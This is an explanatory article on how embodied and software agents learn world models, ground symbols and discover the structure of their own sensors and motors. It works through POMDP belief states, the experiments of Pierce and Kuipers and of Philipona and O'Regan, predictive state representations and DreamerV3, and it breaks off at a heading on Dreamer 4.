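# How embodied and software agents learn their world, ground symbols in it, and know their own hardware

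## What an agent, a channel and a world model are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Agents and Environments* counts a person, a worm, a lamp, a corporation and a program that buys and sells as agents. Everything outside the agent is its environment. The two interact only through channels, the routes by which signals enter or leave the agent, such as a camera, a motor command or a text terminal. Another section of the same textbook, *Agents Situated in Environments*, concludes that something can affect what an agent does only if it affects one of the agent's inputs.

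A robot arm reaching for a mug receives only an array of brightness values, which the mug and other things helped to cause. A program working with a folder receives only characters that another program printed. To deal competently with mugs or folders, an agent has to build that competence out of regularities in the signals, or its designers have to build it in.

One old idea is that an agent carries a model of its surroundings and tries out actions on it before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the world in their minds. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 implemented the idea in a program that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

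### Two agents and their channels

Two examples illustrate these terms. The first is a robot arm bolted to a bench, with a camera above it and a sensor in each joint. Its task is to put a mug on a shelf. The second is a program that works through a command line, the text window in which a user types instructions to a computer. Its task is to find out why a nightly backup fails and fix it.

| | Robot arm | Command-line program |
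|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Pixel values from the camera; the angle and speed of each joint | The text that commands print, including error messages |
| What goes out | A voltage for each motor | A line of text, which the computer executes as a command |
| What stays hidden | The mug's weight, whatever stands behind it, the friction of the shelf, wear in the gears | Files the program has not listed, other users' processes, the state of the network, the physical machine |

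An agent's command doesn't always produce the intended outcome. Poole and Mackworth describe a robot that is ordered to travel due east at one metre per second but goes only roughly that fast and roughly east, because motors are noisy and a moving body has momentum. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that transitions in digital environments are largely deterministic but branch heavily, through error codes, permission checks and edge cases. For example, a command to copy a file either copies it or prints "Permission denied" and copies nothing. Digital environments are convenient for research because anyone who doubts a prediction can run the command and compare the result.

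### The decision process in two lines

An observation is what reaches the agent through its input channels at one step, such as one camera frame with one set of joint readings, or one screenful of text. An action is what the agent sends out at one step. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present.

The hidden state is the set of facts about the environment that determine what happens next, whether or not the agent can observe them. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto require the state to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The position of a swinging arm is not enough, because two arms in the same position with different speeds will be in different places a moment later. Position and speed together come closer, but the state should also include the mug's weight.

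The transition function gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on its history and goal.

With s for the state, a for the action, o for the observation and t for the time step, the environment's side of this fits in two lines, here in the notation of Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, slightly shortened:

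sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ ~ p( · | sₜ)

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". For the arm, the upper line means that the next positions of the mug and joints depend, with some randomness, on their current positions, their motion and the voltages sent to the motors. The lower line means that the camera and joint sensor readings depend on the true arrangement of things but are not identical to it. For the program, the upper line covers what a command does to files and processes, and the lower line covers what appears on the screen, provided that text waiting on the terminal counts as part of the state. A third line describes the agent's side: aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, g), where π is the policy, h the history and g the goal.

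The whole arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its full definition also includes a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing.

A policy should take the history as input, not just the latest observation, because the latest observation may not reveal the current state. For example, a command-line prompt that is only a dollar sign looks the same in every folder, so a program that forgets its earlier change-of-folder commands may delete the wrong files. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought this framework from operations research into AI, gives a numerical example. A robot stands in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different; the other three look identical. A command to go east or west works nine times in ten and otherwise moves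 the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into the end of the row, it stays put.

At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started in square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point becomes much less likely. The probabilities that it is now in squares 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although its view has not changed, the robot is now about three-quarters sure that it is in square 4, at the east end.

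Kaelbling and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. To update it, the robot applies the transition function to the old probabilities, weights each resulting state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the history about where the robot is.

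But the recipe requires knowing both lines of the decision process, and neither the arm nor the program starts with them. Learning systems usually use a latent state instead, a compressed summary of the history that training has made useful for prediction. Nobody specifies in advance what its numbers represent.

The framework also does not distinguish between acting and looking. Listing a folder changes almost nothing but gives the program a lot of information. Nudging the mug moves it a little and gives some evidence about its weight.

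### Three things that go by the name "world model"

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds the label on learned transition models for planning, on video generators with no notion of action, on language models and on medical simulators. Zhu adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Much of the confusion comes from running together three abilities, which Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFoundry*, set out in a single line (with a in place of their symbol for an action):

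zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ),  zₜ₊₁ ~ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ),  ôₜ₊₁ ~ g( · | zₜ₊₁)

Here z is the latent state, and g, which earlier stood for the goal, now stands for a decoder that turns a predicted state into a predicted observation, ô.

The function q gives a representation of the present state. The arm has this representation if something inside it registers that the mug is upright and ten centimetres to the left of the gripper. Andreas uses this sense of "world model" in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, when asking whether networks trained to generate text build representations of the world that the text describes.

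The function p predicts the next state, for example what will happen to the mug if the gripper closes now, or what the terminal will print if the program deletes last week's archive.

A simulator applies p repeatedly, starting each prediction from the previous one. The arm could use a simulator to predict the entire reach, grasp and lift before any motor turned.

A system can register where a mug is without being able to predict what pushing it would do. A system that predicts single steps well can still simulate long runs badly, because errors compound. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the rest, a fifty-step run comes out right only about 36 per cent of the time. *PatchWorld* (2026), which builds world models as executable programs, reports this problem in text environments, where small wording errors accumulate as each prediction becomes the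 next input. On a word-overlap score where 1 is perfect, its best model reached 0.58 after five steps, and two rival program-based methods reached 0.57 and 0.51.

Chu and colleagues set three conditions for a one-step predictor to count as a simulator. Its runs must stay usable over many steps, they must change in sensible ways when the actions change, and they must obey the laws of the domain, so that mugs do not pass through shelves and programs do not call functions that do not exist. None of these conditions guarantees the others. For example, a video model might produce a smooth, coherent film of an arm lifting a mug, but produce the same film whatever the motors did. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) argues that learned models still fall markedly short of a rigorous simulator, with gaps in how precisely users can control them, how much of the state they report and how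 far anyone can verify their output.

From here on, "world model" without further description means the predictor, a learned model of how the environment changes, usually in response to the agent's actions. We use the term this way because predictions can be checked against the next observation, while representations are much harder to test. An agent also needs at least a predictor to plan, that is, to choose actions by comparing their predicted consequences. The Shanghai team, however, hold that understanding the present situation should come first and that prediction should serve it. Tian and colleagues reserve the term "generative world model" for systems that also maintain a persistent state and correct it as observations arrive.

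A policy, by contrast, need not predict anything. An arm trained to copy human demonstrations may pick up the mug every time and contain no usable answer to the question of what would have happened had it pushed instead. (Whether a very capable policy can really do without such answers is another matter, since a recent theorem holds that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.)

### Grounding

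Grounding is the connection that makes a symbol refer to something in the world for the agent that uses it. For the arm, the word "mug" might select a region of the camera image, call up a way of closing the gripper and set an expectation of how the object will behave when lifted. The arm can then be wrong about mugs and detect the error. In a system that holds only a dictionary, each symbol leads only to other symbols. A mug is a large cup, a cup is a small vessel for drinking, and a vessel is a container such as a cup. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that someone who understood none of the symbols to begin with could follow such definitions forever without learning what any symbol refers to. The command-line program falls between these two cases. It may have only dictionary relations for "mug", but it can use the file name "backup.log" to open, search or delete the file, and it gets an error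 message if the file is not there.

### Where the agent stops

Sutton and Barto advise against counting the arm's motors as part of the agent, though it seems natural to do so. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including motors, linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. The agent may still know about things outside this boundary, which marks only the limit of its control. Poole and Mackworth define an agent as a body and a controller, but they too group the body with its surroundings when they analyse how the controller works through time.

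The line between agent and environment is to some extent a matter of choice. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the same problem may have several formulations, often depending on how one treats a pre-processing step. If software turns camera frames into mug coordinates, one can count it as part of the agent, which then observes pixels, or as part of the environment, in which case the agent observes coordinates. For questions about what an agent can learn about its own hardware, it is convenient to draw the line at the controller's inputs and outputs, so that the body and the computer, like the mug, are things for the agent to learn about.

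An agent can observe some of that hardware. The arm receives its elbow angle at every step, but no channel reports the wear in the elbow's gears, which shows up, if at all, when the same voltage begins to produce a different movement. The program can query the operating system for the processor's name, but the reply is text produced by other software, which might be mistaken or set up to give a false answer. If the program is a language model, the terminal may belong to one machine while the model runs on another in a data centre, and then the text does not describe the agent's own computer.

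Unlike the mug, hardware also carries out the agent's policy. A faulty memory chip could change which command the program issues even if the program's inputs were the same. The rule that only inputs can affect an agent's actions therefore holds for the agent as its designers specified it but can fail for the physical machine. Poole and Mackworth allow for something similar on the output side with a robot's stop button, which halts the body without going through the controller. In such cases, the agent can learn that something happened only if the effects come back through an input channel.

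### The order of work

An agent that began with only raw channels would first have to find structure in them, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to change together, or that certain numbers always change when a certain voltage does. It could then learn to predict what its actions do. Those predictions need testing, because an agent can succeed at a task with a good policy and no world model. Symbols come next, because a word can only connect to a distinction the agent can already draw. Modelling its own hardware uses all of these steps again, but is harder because the agent can observe only part of the hardware and cannot separate itself from it. Real systems rarely follow this order. A language model starts with a vast number of words and acquires channels to anything else later, if at all, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether its words are grounded.

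## Finding structure in unlabelled sensors and motors

Suppose the robot arm's controller has no wiring diagram. At every step it receives a long list of numbers and sends out another, without being told which inputs come from the camera or which output drives the elbow. It could still learn a good deal, because the body and the room create patterns in the numbers. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

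Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, turned this idea into a procedure that starts with unlabelled numbers and ends with a rough map of a room. Their learning program is given the number of inputs and outputs, the fact that nothing changes when every output is zero, and general-purpose methods from statistics and control theory. It starts with no concept of a wall, a wheel or a direction.

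### From random movement to a layout of the sensors

Their main robot is a simulated point in a room six metres by four. It has 29 inputs. Twenty-four give the distance to the nearest obstacle in directions all round the robot, up to one metre, though one is broken and always reads 0.2. The other five are a battery gauge and four compass signals. The two outputs set the speeds of a right and a left tread, as on a tank.

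The program begins by moving at random. It picks a pair of motor values, holds them for one second and picks another pair. After five simulated minutes it has 3,000 readings from each sensor, and it compares every sensor with every other. One measure is the average gap between their simultaneous readings:

d(i, j) = average over time of | xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t) |

The other measure compares how often each sensor takes each value, regardless of when. This separates, for example, a touch sensor that only gives 0 or 1 from a light sensor whose values vary smoothly. Two sensors count as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them is less than twice the difference between each sensor and its own closest match. The program then groups all sensors linked by a chain of similar neighbours, so distance sensors on opposite sides of the ring share a group even though they often fail this test. The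 23 working distance sensors formed one group, while the broken sensor, the battery gauge and the four compass signals each stayed alone.

The program uses the sizes of the differences to work out where each sensor sits, which grouping does not show. For example, four light sensors on wires A to D sit at unknown positions along a strip, and the agent takes three readings from each as the light changes.

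| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment 1 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| Moment 2 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Moment 3 | 11 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

A and B differ by 4, 2 and 6, an average of 4. The other averages are 4 for A and C, 2 for A and D, 8 for B and C, 2 for B and D, and 6 for C and D. B and C differ most, so they go at the ends, with B at 0 and C at 8. A differs from each by 4, so it goes at 4. D differs from B by 2 and from C by 6, so it goes at 2. This puts A and D 2 apart, which matches their average difference. The order along the strip is B, D, A, C, with a wider gap before C. The mirror image fits equally well, and the distances are in units of brightness rather than centimetres.

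All six differences in this example fit on a line. Three sensors that each differed from the others by 2 would need a triangle instead, so the differences also indicate how many dimensions the layout needs. For larger groups, Pierce and Kuipers use metric scaling, a statistical technique that finds positions whose distances match a table of differences and ranks the dimensions by how much each contributes. The program keeps the dimensions before the sharpest drop in contribution, then adjusts the points to improve the fit. The distance sensors came out as a ring in two dimensions, with a gap where the broken one belonged. The same steps recovered the five-by-five grid of a simulated camera that moved over a photograph.

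### What the motors do

Once the sensors have positions, the program can detect a pattern that moves across them. At each sensor, it multiplies the change in the reading over time by the difference between that reading and its neighbours', which gives an arrow that roughly represents the motion there. It tries many pairs of motor values, each in many places, and averages the arrows for each pair. It then applies principal component analysis to these averages to find a few basic patterns whose mixtures account for most of the variation.

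The strongest pattern was a rotation and the next was a forward movement. The program then searched for motor values that produced each one, which gave it a control for turning and a control for advancing. The turning values were (−0.66, 0.74), which drive the treads in opposite directions, and the advancing values were (0.74, 0.68), which drive them almost equally. This search matters because the strengths of the patterns alone would hardly have shown how many controls the robot has. The advancing pattern had a strength of 0.35, and the next pattern had 0.27. The program found the same two controls on a second simulated robot, whose motors controlled turning and advancing directly, because the method defines controls by their effect on the sensors.

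### From features to places

The program next looks for a quantity it can control. It generates candidates from the raw inputs, such as single readings, the largest and smallest values in a group, and low points in the ring of distances. It keeps only those that the controls affect in a way it can predict. A single distance reading fails because it changes unpredictably as the robot turns. The only candidate that passes is the low point in the ring, which is the distance to a nearby wall. Turning leaves this distance unchanged. The effect of advancing depends on which sensor gives the low point, so the program treats the 23 possibilities as separate cases. In two of them, where the wall is directly to the left or right, advancing also leaves the distance unchanged.

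Those facts are enough to build control laws, which are rules that compute motor values from the current sensor readings. One kind of law brings the robot to a target distance from a wall. Another moves the robot forward at that distance and turns it to correct small errors. The robot therefore follows walls, although nobody gave it that goal.

Each of these behaviours runs until it finishes or until another becomes available, for instance at a corner. The program then records the sensor readings as a "view", treating nearly identical readings as the same view. This reduces continuous motion to a list of entries of the form "from this view, this behaviour leads to that view", which is an elementary world model. In the demonstration, a person chose the behaviours. The program recorded 12 views as the robot went round the room, and recognised the starting corner when the robot returned. Pierce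 and Kuipers only outline what to do when two places give the same readings. Belief states solve this problem for an agent that already knows its transition function.

They present the work as an existence proof, which seems right. The learned behaviours carried over to other rooms with straight walls, but the list of candidate features suits a robot with a ring of distance sensors, and they expected to need new features for the camera.

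### Inferring the dimension of space

Recovering the sensor layout this way requires each wire to carry one sensor's signal. If every wire carried a random mix of all the sensors' signals, neighbouring wires would no longer belong to neighbouring sensors, and the average differences would give little information about position. In *Is there something out there?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal proposed a method that does not depend on how the signals are coded, and applied it to a simulated organism with arbitrary wiring.

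The method relies on the fact that some sensory changes can be caused by either the agent or its surroundings. A lamp looks closer if the agent moves towards it or if the lamp moves towards the agent. Other changes have only one possible source, such as a blink, which comes from the body, or one lamp moving away from another, which happens in the world. The changes that can come from either source characterize space, and the agent can count them even though it can't observe them separately.

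For small movements, sensory changes add like arrows. The agent can therefore count how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the others would produce them. Let B be the set of changes that the body can cause alone, E the set that the environment can cause alone, and B + E everything they can cause together. A standard result in linear algebra gives the size of the overlap:

dim(B ∩ E) = dim B + dim E − dim(B + E)

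For example, an agent on a flat surface might look at a rigid scene that can also slide about on that surface. The agent and the scene can each move forwards, move sideways or turn, so each can produce three independent sensory changes. The senses register only their relative position, so there are still three independent changes when both move. The agent's movements and the scene's movements therefore have 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 independent sensory changes in common.

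If the agent also has a pupil that can widen, and one of several lamps in the scene can change colour, the body alone causes four independent changes, and so does the environment alone. Together they cause five: the three shared movements, the pupil and the colour. The sum is 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, as before, because changes that only the body or only the environment can cause cancel out.

The answer, three, is the number of independent rigid movements, not of spatial dimensions. A line allows one such movement, a plane three and ordinary space six (three directions to move in and three axes to turn about). In general, a space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2, so the agent can infer from the three movements that its space is two-dimensional.

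The count can also go wrong. Suppose that all the lamps dim together, instead of one changing colour. A wider pupil could cancel the dimming exactly, so the two changes would count as one. The sum would then be 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. The method would treat overall brightness as another spatial movement, because it detects anything that both the body and the world can change.

### A simulated rat's head

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues then ran a fuller simulation in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*. They built a virtual rat's head with 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers, facing nine light sources. A random mixture spread its 90 sensory signals over 300 inputs. Another mixture turned the algorithm's 300 outputs into 16 settings: six for the position and orientation of the head, three for the direction of each eye,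 and one for each pupil and each eyelid.

With the lights still, the algorithm found 14 independent sensory changes rather than 16, because a pupil and its eyelid both only alter the amount of light entering the eye. With the head still and the lights moving, it found 27, three for each light. With both moving, it found 35, so the overlap was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the number of independent ways a rigid object can move in three-dimensional space. The algorithm also recovered motor commands that moved the head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the eyes and eyelids haphazardly. It could not yet separate translations of the head from rotations.

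Philipona and colleagues say that the 2003 method needed unrealistic accuracy, and they offer the new algorithm as a more stable replacement. Another problem is that sensory data form curved sets, so sensory changes add like vectors only for small movements. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) proposes a way to estimate the dimension of these curved sets. An agent can also learn more than the number of dimensions. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), a simulated arm with a retina at its tip learned a space shaped like a plane combined with a circle. The plane matches the retina's position, and the circle matches its orientation.

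The lights stayed still while the rat's algorithm measured the effects of the rat's movements, but a real agent's surroundings might change while it moves. Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, show how an agent might distinguish changes in its surroundings from changes caused by its own movements. Their simulated agent turned a distance sensor at random while a wall occasionally moved between 15 positions. The algorithm grouped combinations of motor setting and sensor reading that often followed one another. Each group corresponded to one position of the wall, so a jump between groups meant that something outside the agent had changed. This works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does.

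### Compensable changes

The underlying idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who called a change in the world compensable if the agent can cancel its sensory effect by moving. If a red ball moves one metre to the left, someone who walks one metre to the left sees the same image as before, but if the ball turns blue, they cannot restore the image by moving.

O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë made a broader claim in 2001, now called sensorimotor contingency theory. It holds that perceiving consists in mastering the regular ways one's movements change one's sensations. On this view, a line is straight if the eye can slide along it without any change in the input, and a shape is a circle if the eye can rotate around its centre without any change. Laflaquière and colleagues use these examples to argue that a robot can sort its inputs by how its movements change them, without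 labels from a designer.

Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, build a notion of space from compensable changes alone. In a simple example, a muscle slides a light sensor along a slot inside the agent. The agent can read the muscle's setting but has no information that settings correspond to positions. At settings 1 to 5 the sensor reads 7, 3, 9, 4, 6. Then the scene shifts, and a second scan gives 2, 7, 3, 9, 4. The agent matches equal readings, finds that the reading from setting 1 now appears at setting 2, the one from 2 at 3, and so on, and stores the rule "add one".

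If a different scene shifts by the same amount, the same rule applies even though all the readings are different. If equal steps of the muscle moved the sensor unequal distances, the rule would be more complicated but would still hold from scene to scene. Such a rule describes a displacement in terms of the agent's own signals, regardless of what moves.

In the two-dimensional simulation, the agent had nine light sensors on a sliding retina and eight sensors that registered the retina's position. It learned 8,281 of these rules. It could then recognise that a circle, a square, a triangle and a star had all made the same shift. It could also tell its own jump from the scene stretching, and treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. The main runs trained the agent on rigid shifts only. In pilot runs that also deformed the scene, the deformations yielded fewer than 3 per cent as many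 matches as rigid shifts did, so a simple cut-off should discard them.

Terekhov and O'Regan argue that an agent can form the notion of space even if space does not exist. They describe an agent that cannot move and hears only continuous notes, but can tune its single receptor to different pitches. When a chord moves up or down the scale, the same matching procedure gives the same kind of rule. For this agent, pitch plays the role of position and a musical interval the role of distance.

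This shows that the procedure needs no prior idea of space. It is weaker support for the suggestion that there may be no physical space, because the procedure still needs a world whose changes apply to every scene, can be undone, and combine into further changes of the same kind. Physical space and a musical scale both have that structure, and a file system may have some of it. If another user moves a folder, a program can switch to the new location and get the same listing as before, whatever the folder contains. Terekhov and O'Regan did not try such a case.

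### When the assumptions fail

Pierce and Kuipers assume that nearby sensors give similar readings and that small movements have small effects. With only four distance sensors, neighbours might differ too much for the program to group them. Real sonar can also break the first assumption, because sound may bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return to the sensor. Text fits these assumptions much less well. Adjacent characters on a terminal need not resemble each other, and changing one letter in a command can change the whole output, so the average difference between characters would reveal very little.

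The agent also has to be able to make the relevant movements. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent has a retina that slides but cannot turn, so it counts position as spatial but puts orientation in the same class as colour. Pierce and Kuipers's program has a related problem with a robot whose ring of distance sensors faces the same way however the robot turns. Turning has no immediate effect on the readings, so the program cannot discover that a turn followed by an advance would take the robot sideways.

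An agent that moves well can still learn the wrong structure, or none, in unsuitable surroundings. Pierce and Kuipers put their robot in a corridor six metres long and half a metre wide. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring gave similar readings because the two walls were always close, so the best layout needed four dimensions instead of two. The program then found three motor controls where there were two. In a circular room it identified the sensors and motors but no quantity it could control, because a robot driving straight ahead beside a curved wall soon changes its distance from the wall. Advancing with a slight turn would have followed the wall, but the program tested only pure turning and pure advancing. An agent that learns from compensable changes learns no rule at all in a uniformly grey scene, because every reading matches every other.

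All of these results come from simulations, and Pierce and Kuipers's main robot had no sensor noise. They note that a physical robot would need a built-in way to avoid obstacles, or it would damage itself during the random phase. The closest physical example they discuss is Lin and Hanson's Ratbot, which had 16 sonar and 16 infrared sensors and learned a map of distinctive places. But a human teacher specified the behaviours it had to learn, such as following a corridor.

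Recent work addresses parts of the problem. *Unsupervised Discovery of Behavioral Primitives from Sensorimotor Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2025) looks for structure in simulated touch, joint and visual signals. Its visual model spreads a quarter of each pixel's value to the pixels directly beside, above and below it, which builds in some of the similarity between neighbours that Pierce and Kuipers's program had to find. *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System* (2025) still relies on random exploration and suggests that built-in curiosity could improve it.

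The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that this problem arises in practice, because a sensor can become unfamiliar when it is damaged or its properties change. It examines how a robot with an unknown sensor should move in order to learn, from scratch, what that sensor will read in each position. The proposed model predicts readings from the robot's state, and the robot's choice of movements determines what data it collects. Unlike Pierce and Kuipers's program, this robot already knows the geometry of its joints and limbs, which other robots have had to learn.

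## Learning to predict what actions do

The list of views and behaviours that Pierce and Kuipers's program built is a very small world model. Larger models differ mainly in what they predict. A model might predict the next entry in a list of states, the next camera frame, a compressed description of that frame, or only future rewards. This choice determines what information the model retains after training, and so which questions the agent can use it to answer.

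### Counting transitions

The simplest world model is a table of counts. Suppose the robot arm can recognise three states (the mug is on the bench, in the gripper or on the shelf) and has recorded the results of 40 actions.

| Mug was | Action | Tries | Then on bench | Then in gripper | Then on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On bench | Grasp | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| In gripper | Place quickly | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
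| In gripper | Place slowly | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Dividing each count by the number of tries gives an estimate of the transition function. For example, a grasp that worked in 16 of 20 tries has an estimated success probability of 0.8. These estimates make the recorded results as likely as possible, so counting is a simple case of maximum likelihood, the training objective behind many larger models.

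The goal is to get the mug onto the shelf in as few steps as possible. Placing it quickly looks better, because it works six times in ten rather than five. But a failed quick placement drops the mug back on the bench, while a failed slow one leaves it in the gripper. Let B and G be the expected numbers of steps to the shelf from the bench and from the gripper. A grasp takes one step and fails a fifth of the time:

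B = 1 + 0.2B + 0.8G, so B = 1.25 + G

With slow placing, G = 1 + 0.5G, so G = 2. With quick placing, G = 1 + 0.4B, so G = 2.5. The arm should place the mug slowly.

This calculation treats the estimates as the true probabilities, which Zhu calls certainty equivalence. Ten tries per action is a small sample. If one more quick placement had succeeded, its G would have been about 1.96 and the plan would have changed.

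A table works well when there are few states and the agent can recognise all of them. It does not generalise between similar states, so experience with a mug in one position does not help predict what happens to a mug a centimetre away. It also cannot predict the effects of actions the agent has never tried. For quantities that vary smoothly, engineers often fit a formula instead, such as sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ, and choose the matrices A and B that minimise the squared error in predicting the next state. Such a formula can predict positions the agent has never visited, but only if the system is close to linear.

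### Describing a situation by the results of tests

Neither method works if the agent cannot observe the state. *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning* (Hemion, 2016) describes an agent that can get two different sensor readings from the same motor position because something outside the agent has changed. Without memory, the agent can only guess which reading it will get.

A belief state would solve this problem, but it requires a list of the hidden states. Predictive state representations don't need this list because they describe a situation entirely by predictions about what the agent would observe. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions now. The agent keeps the predictions for a few "core" tests and can calculate the prediction for any other test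 from these.

For example, suppose the arm handles mugs with lids, half of them full. A full mug strains the motor in nine lifts out of ten and an empty one in one out of ten. Let p be the predicted probability that the next lift strains the motor, which starts at 0.5. If the arm lifts many mugs several times each, it can discover that the probability of an easy lift followed by a strained one is always 0.09, whatever happened before. (It is 0.1 × 0.9 for a full mug and 0.9 × 0.1 for an empty one.) The second lift is as likely to strain the motor as the first, so the probability of two strained lifts in a row is p − 0.09. After one strained lift, the new prediction is therefore

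(p − 0.09) / p = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

After one easy lift it would be 0.09 / (1 − p), or 0.18. The agent can use p as it would use a belief about whether the mug is full, without needing a concept of fullness.

Training fits the predictions to how often each test result occurs. The representation keeps everything that affects future observations and discards hidden differences that no test would reveal, such as which of two equally heavy liquids is in the mug. This is attractive when nobody knows what the hidden states are, because the agent can check each prediction by experiment. With a camera, however, the number of possible tests is enormous, and choosing the core ones is difficult. Zhu suggests that modern latent-state models can be understood as neural networks that learn approximate versions of this representation.

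### Predicting the next observation

Another option is to predict the next camera frame or the next screenful of text. The usual objective is to choose the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

Σ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

over all the recorded steps. This retains anything visible, including details that no current task needs, and a person can look at the predictions and judge them. It is a reasonable choice when the future tasks are unknown. The disadvantage is that the model spends much of its capacity on wood grain and shadows. A model that outputs a single image and minimises squared error also averages the possible futures. If a tipped mug is equally likely to roll left or right, the best single image shows two faint mugs. Models that sample one of the possible futures avoid this.

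In a 2018 paper also called *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reduced the computation needed for prediction by compressing the frames first. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the previous ones and the action, and a very small controller chose the actions. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits them with showing that an agent could train entirely inside a "dream" made of these predictions and then use what it had learned outside it, which in their experiment meant in the actual video game.

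### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and various colleagues have developed this idea since 2019 in a series of agents called Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state consists of a recurrent memory m, which carries information from step to step, and a code z for the present moment. (They write h for the memory, but h already stands for the history here.)

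mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | mₜ)

The function f updates the memory after each action. The encoder q produces a code from the memory and the new observation, while the predictor p predicts that code from the memory alone. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts the design to search for failures in trained agents, explains that the model uses the predicted codes in imagination because there are no new observations. Other networks use the memory and the code to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

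The training objective penalises errors in those reconstructions and predictions. It also pulls the guess towards the encoder's code and, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the code towards the guess, which favours codes that are easy to predict. The encoder could make its codes easy to predict by leaving out all information, so DreamerV3 switches off both pulls once the mismatch is below about 1.44 bits. Training then concentrates on the reconstructions and predictions.

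The policy, called the actor, learns from imagined experience. Training starts from recorded situations and generates 15 imagined steps from each. A further network, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow from a state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target that combines imagined rewards with the critic's estimates, here in slightly different symbols:

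Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets the weight given to the rest of the imagined run. For example, suppose a run has two steps with rewards of 0 and 1, and the critic's estimates for the states after them are 2 and 4. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the target for the second step is 1 + 4 = 5, and the target for the first is 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. Training moves the critic's estimates towards these targets and makes actions more likely if they did better than the critic's estimates.

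When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. In training, it looks only 15 steps ahead. In the video game Minecraft, at 20 steps a second, that is three-quarters of a second, whereas an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. More distant rewards can influence the actor only through the critic.

The preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed scores, all obtained with the same learning settings.

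| Benchmark | Tasks and data | DreamerV3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 57 games, 200 million frames each | Median 830% of a human player's score | MuZero, 693% |
| Atari with little data | 26 games, 400,000 frames each | Mean 125% of a human player's score | IRIS, 105% |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 games, 50 million frames each | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 |
| DMLab, tasks in 3D spaces | 30 tasks, 100 million steps each | 71.4% of human score, capped | IMPALA, 66.3% with ten times the data |
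| Simulated robot control from images | 20 tasks, 1 million steps each | Mean 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 |
| Minecraft | 1 task, 100 million steps | 9.1 points, with one for each of 12 items | IMPALA, 7.1 |

DreamerV3 does not outperform other methods on every measure. On Atari with little data, its median was 49 per cent, slightly below TWM's 51 per cent, and EfficientZero reached a mean of 190 per cent under altered game settings. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training without any human examples, but by the end of training the agents found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

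### Dreamer 4 and what followed

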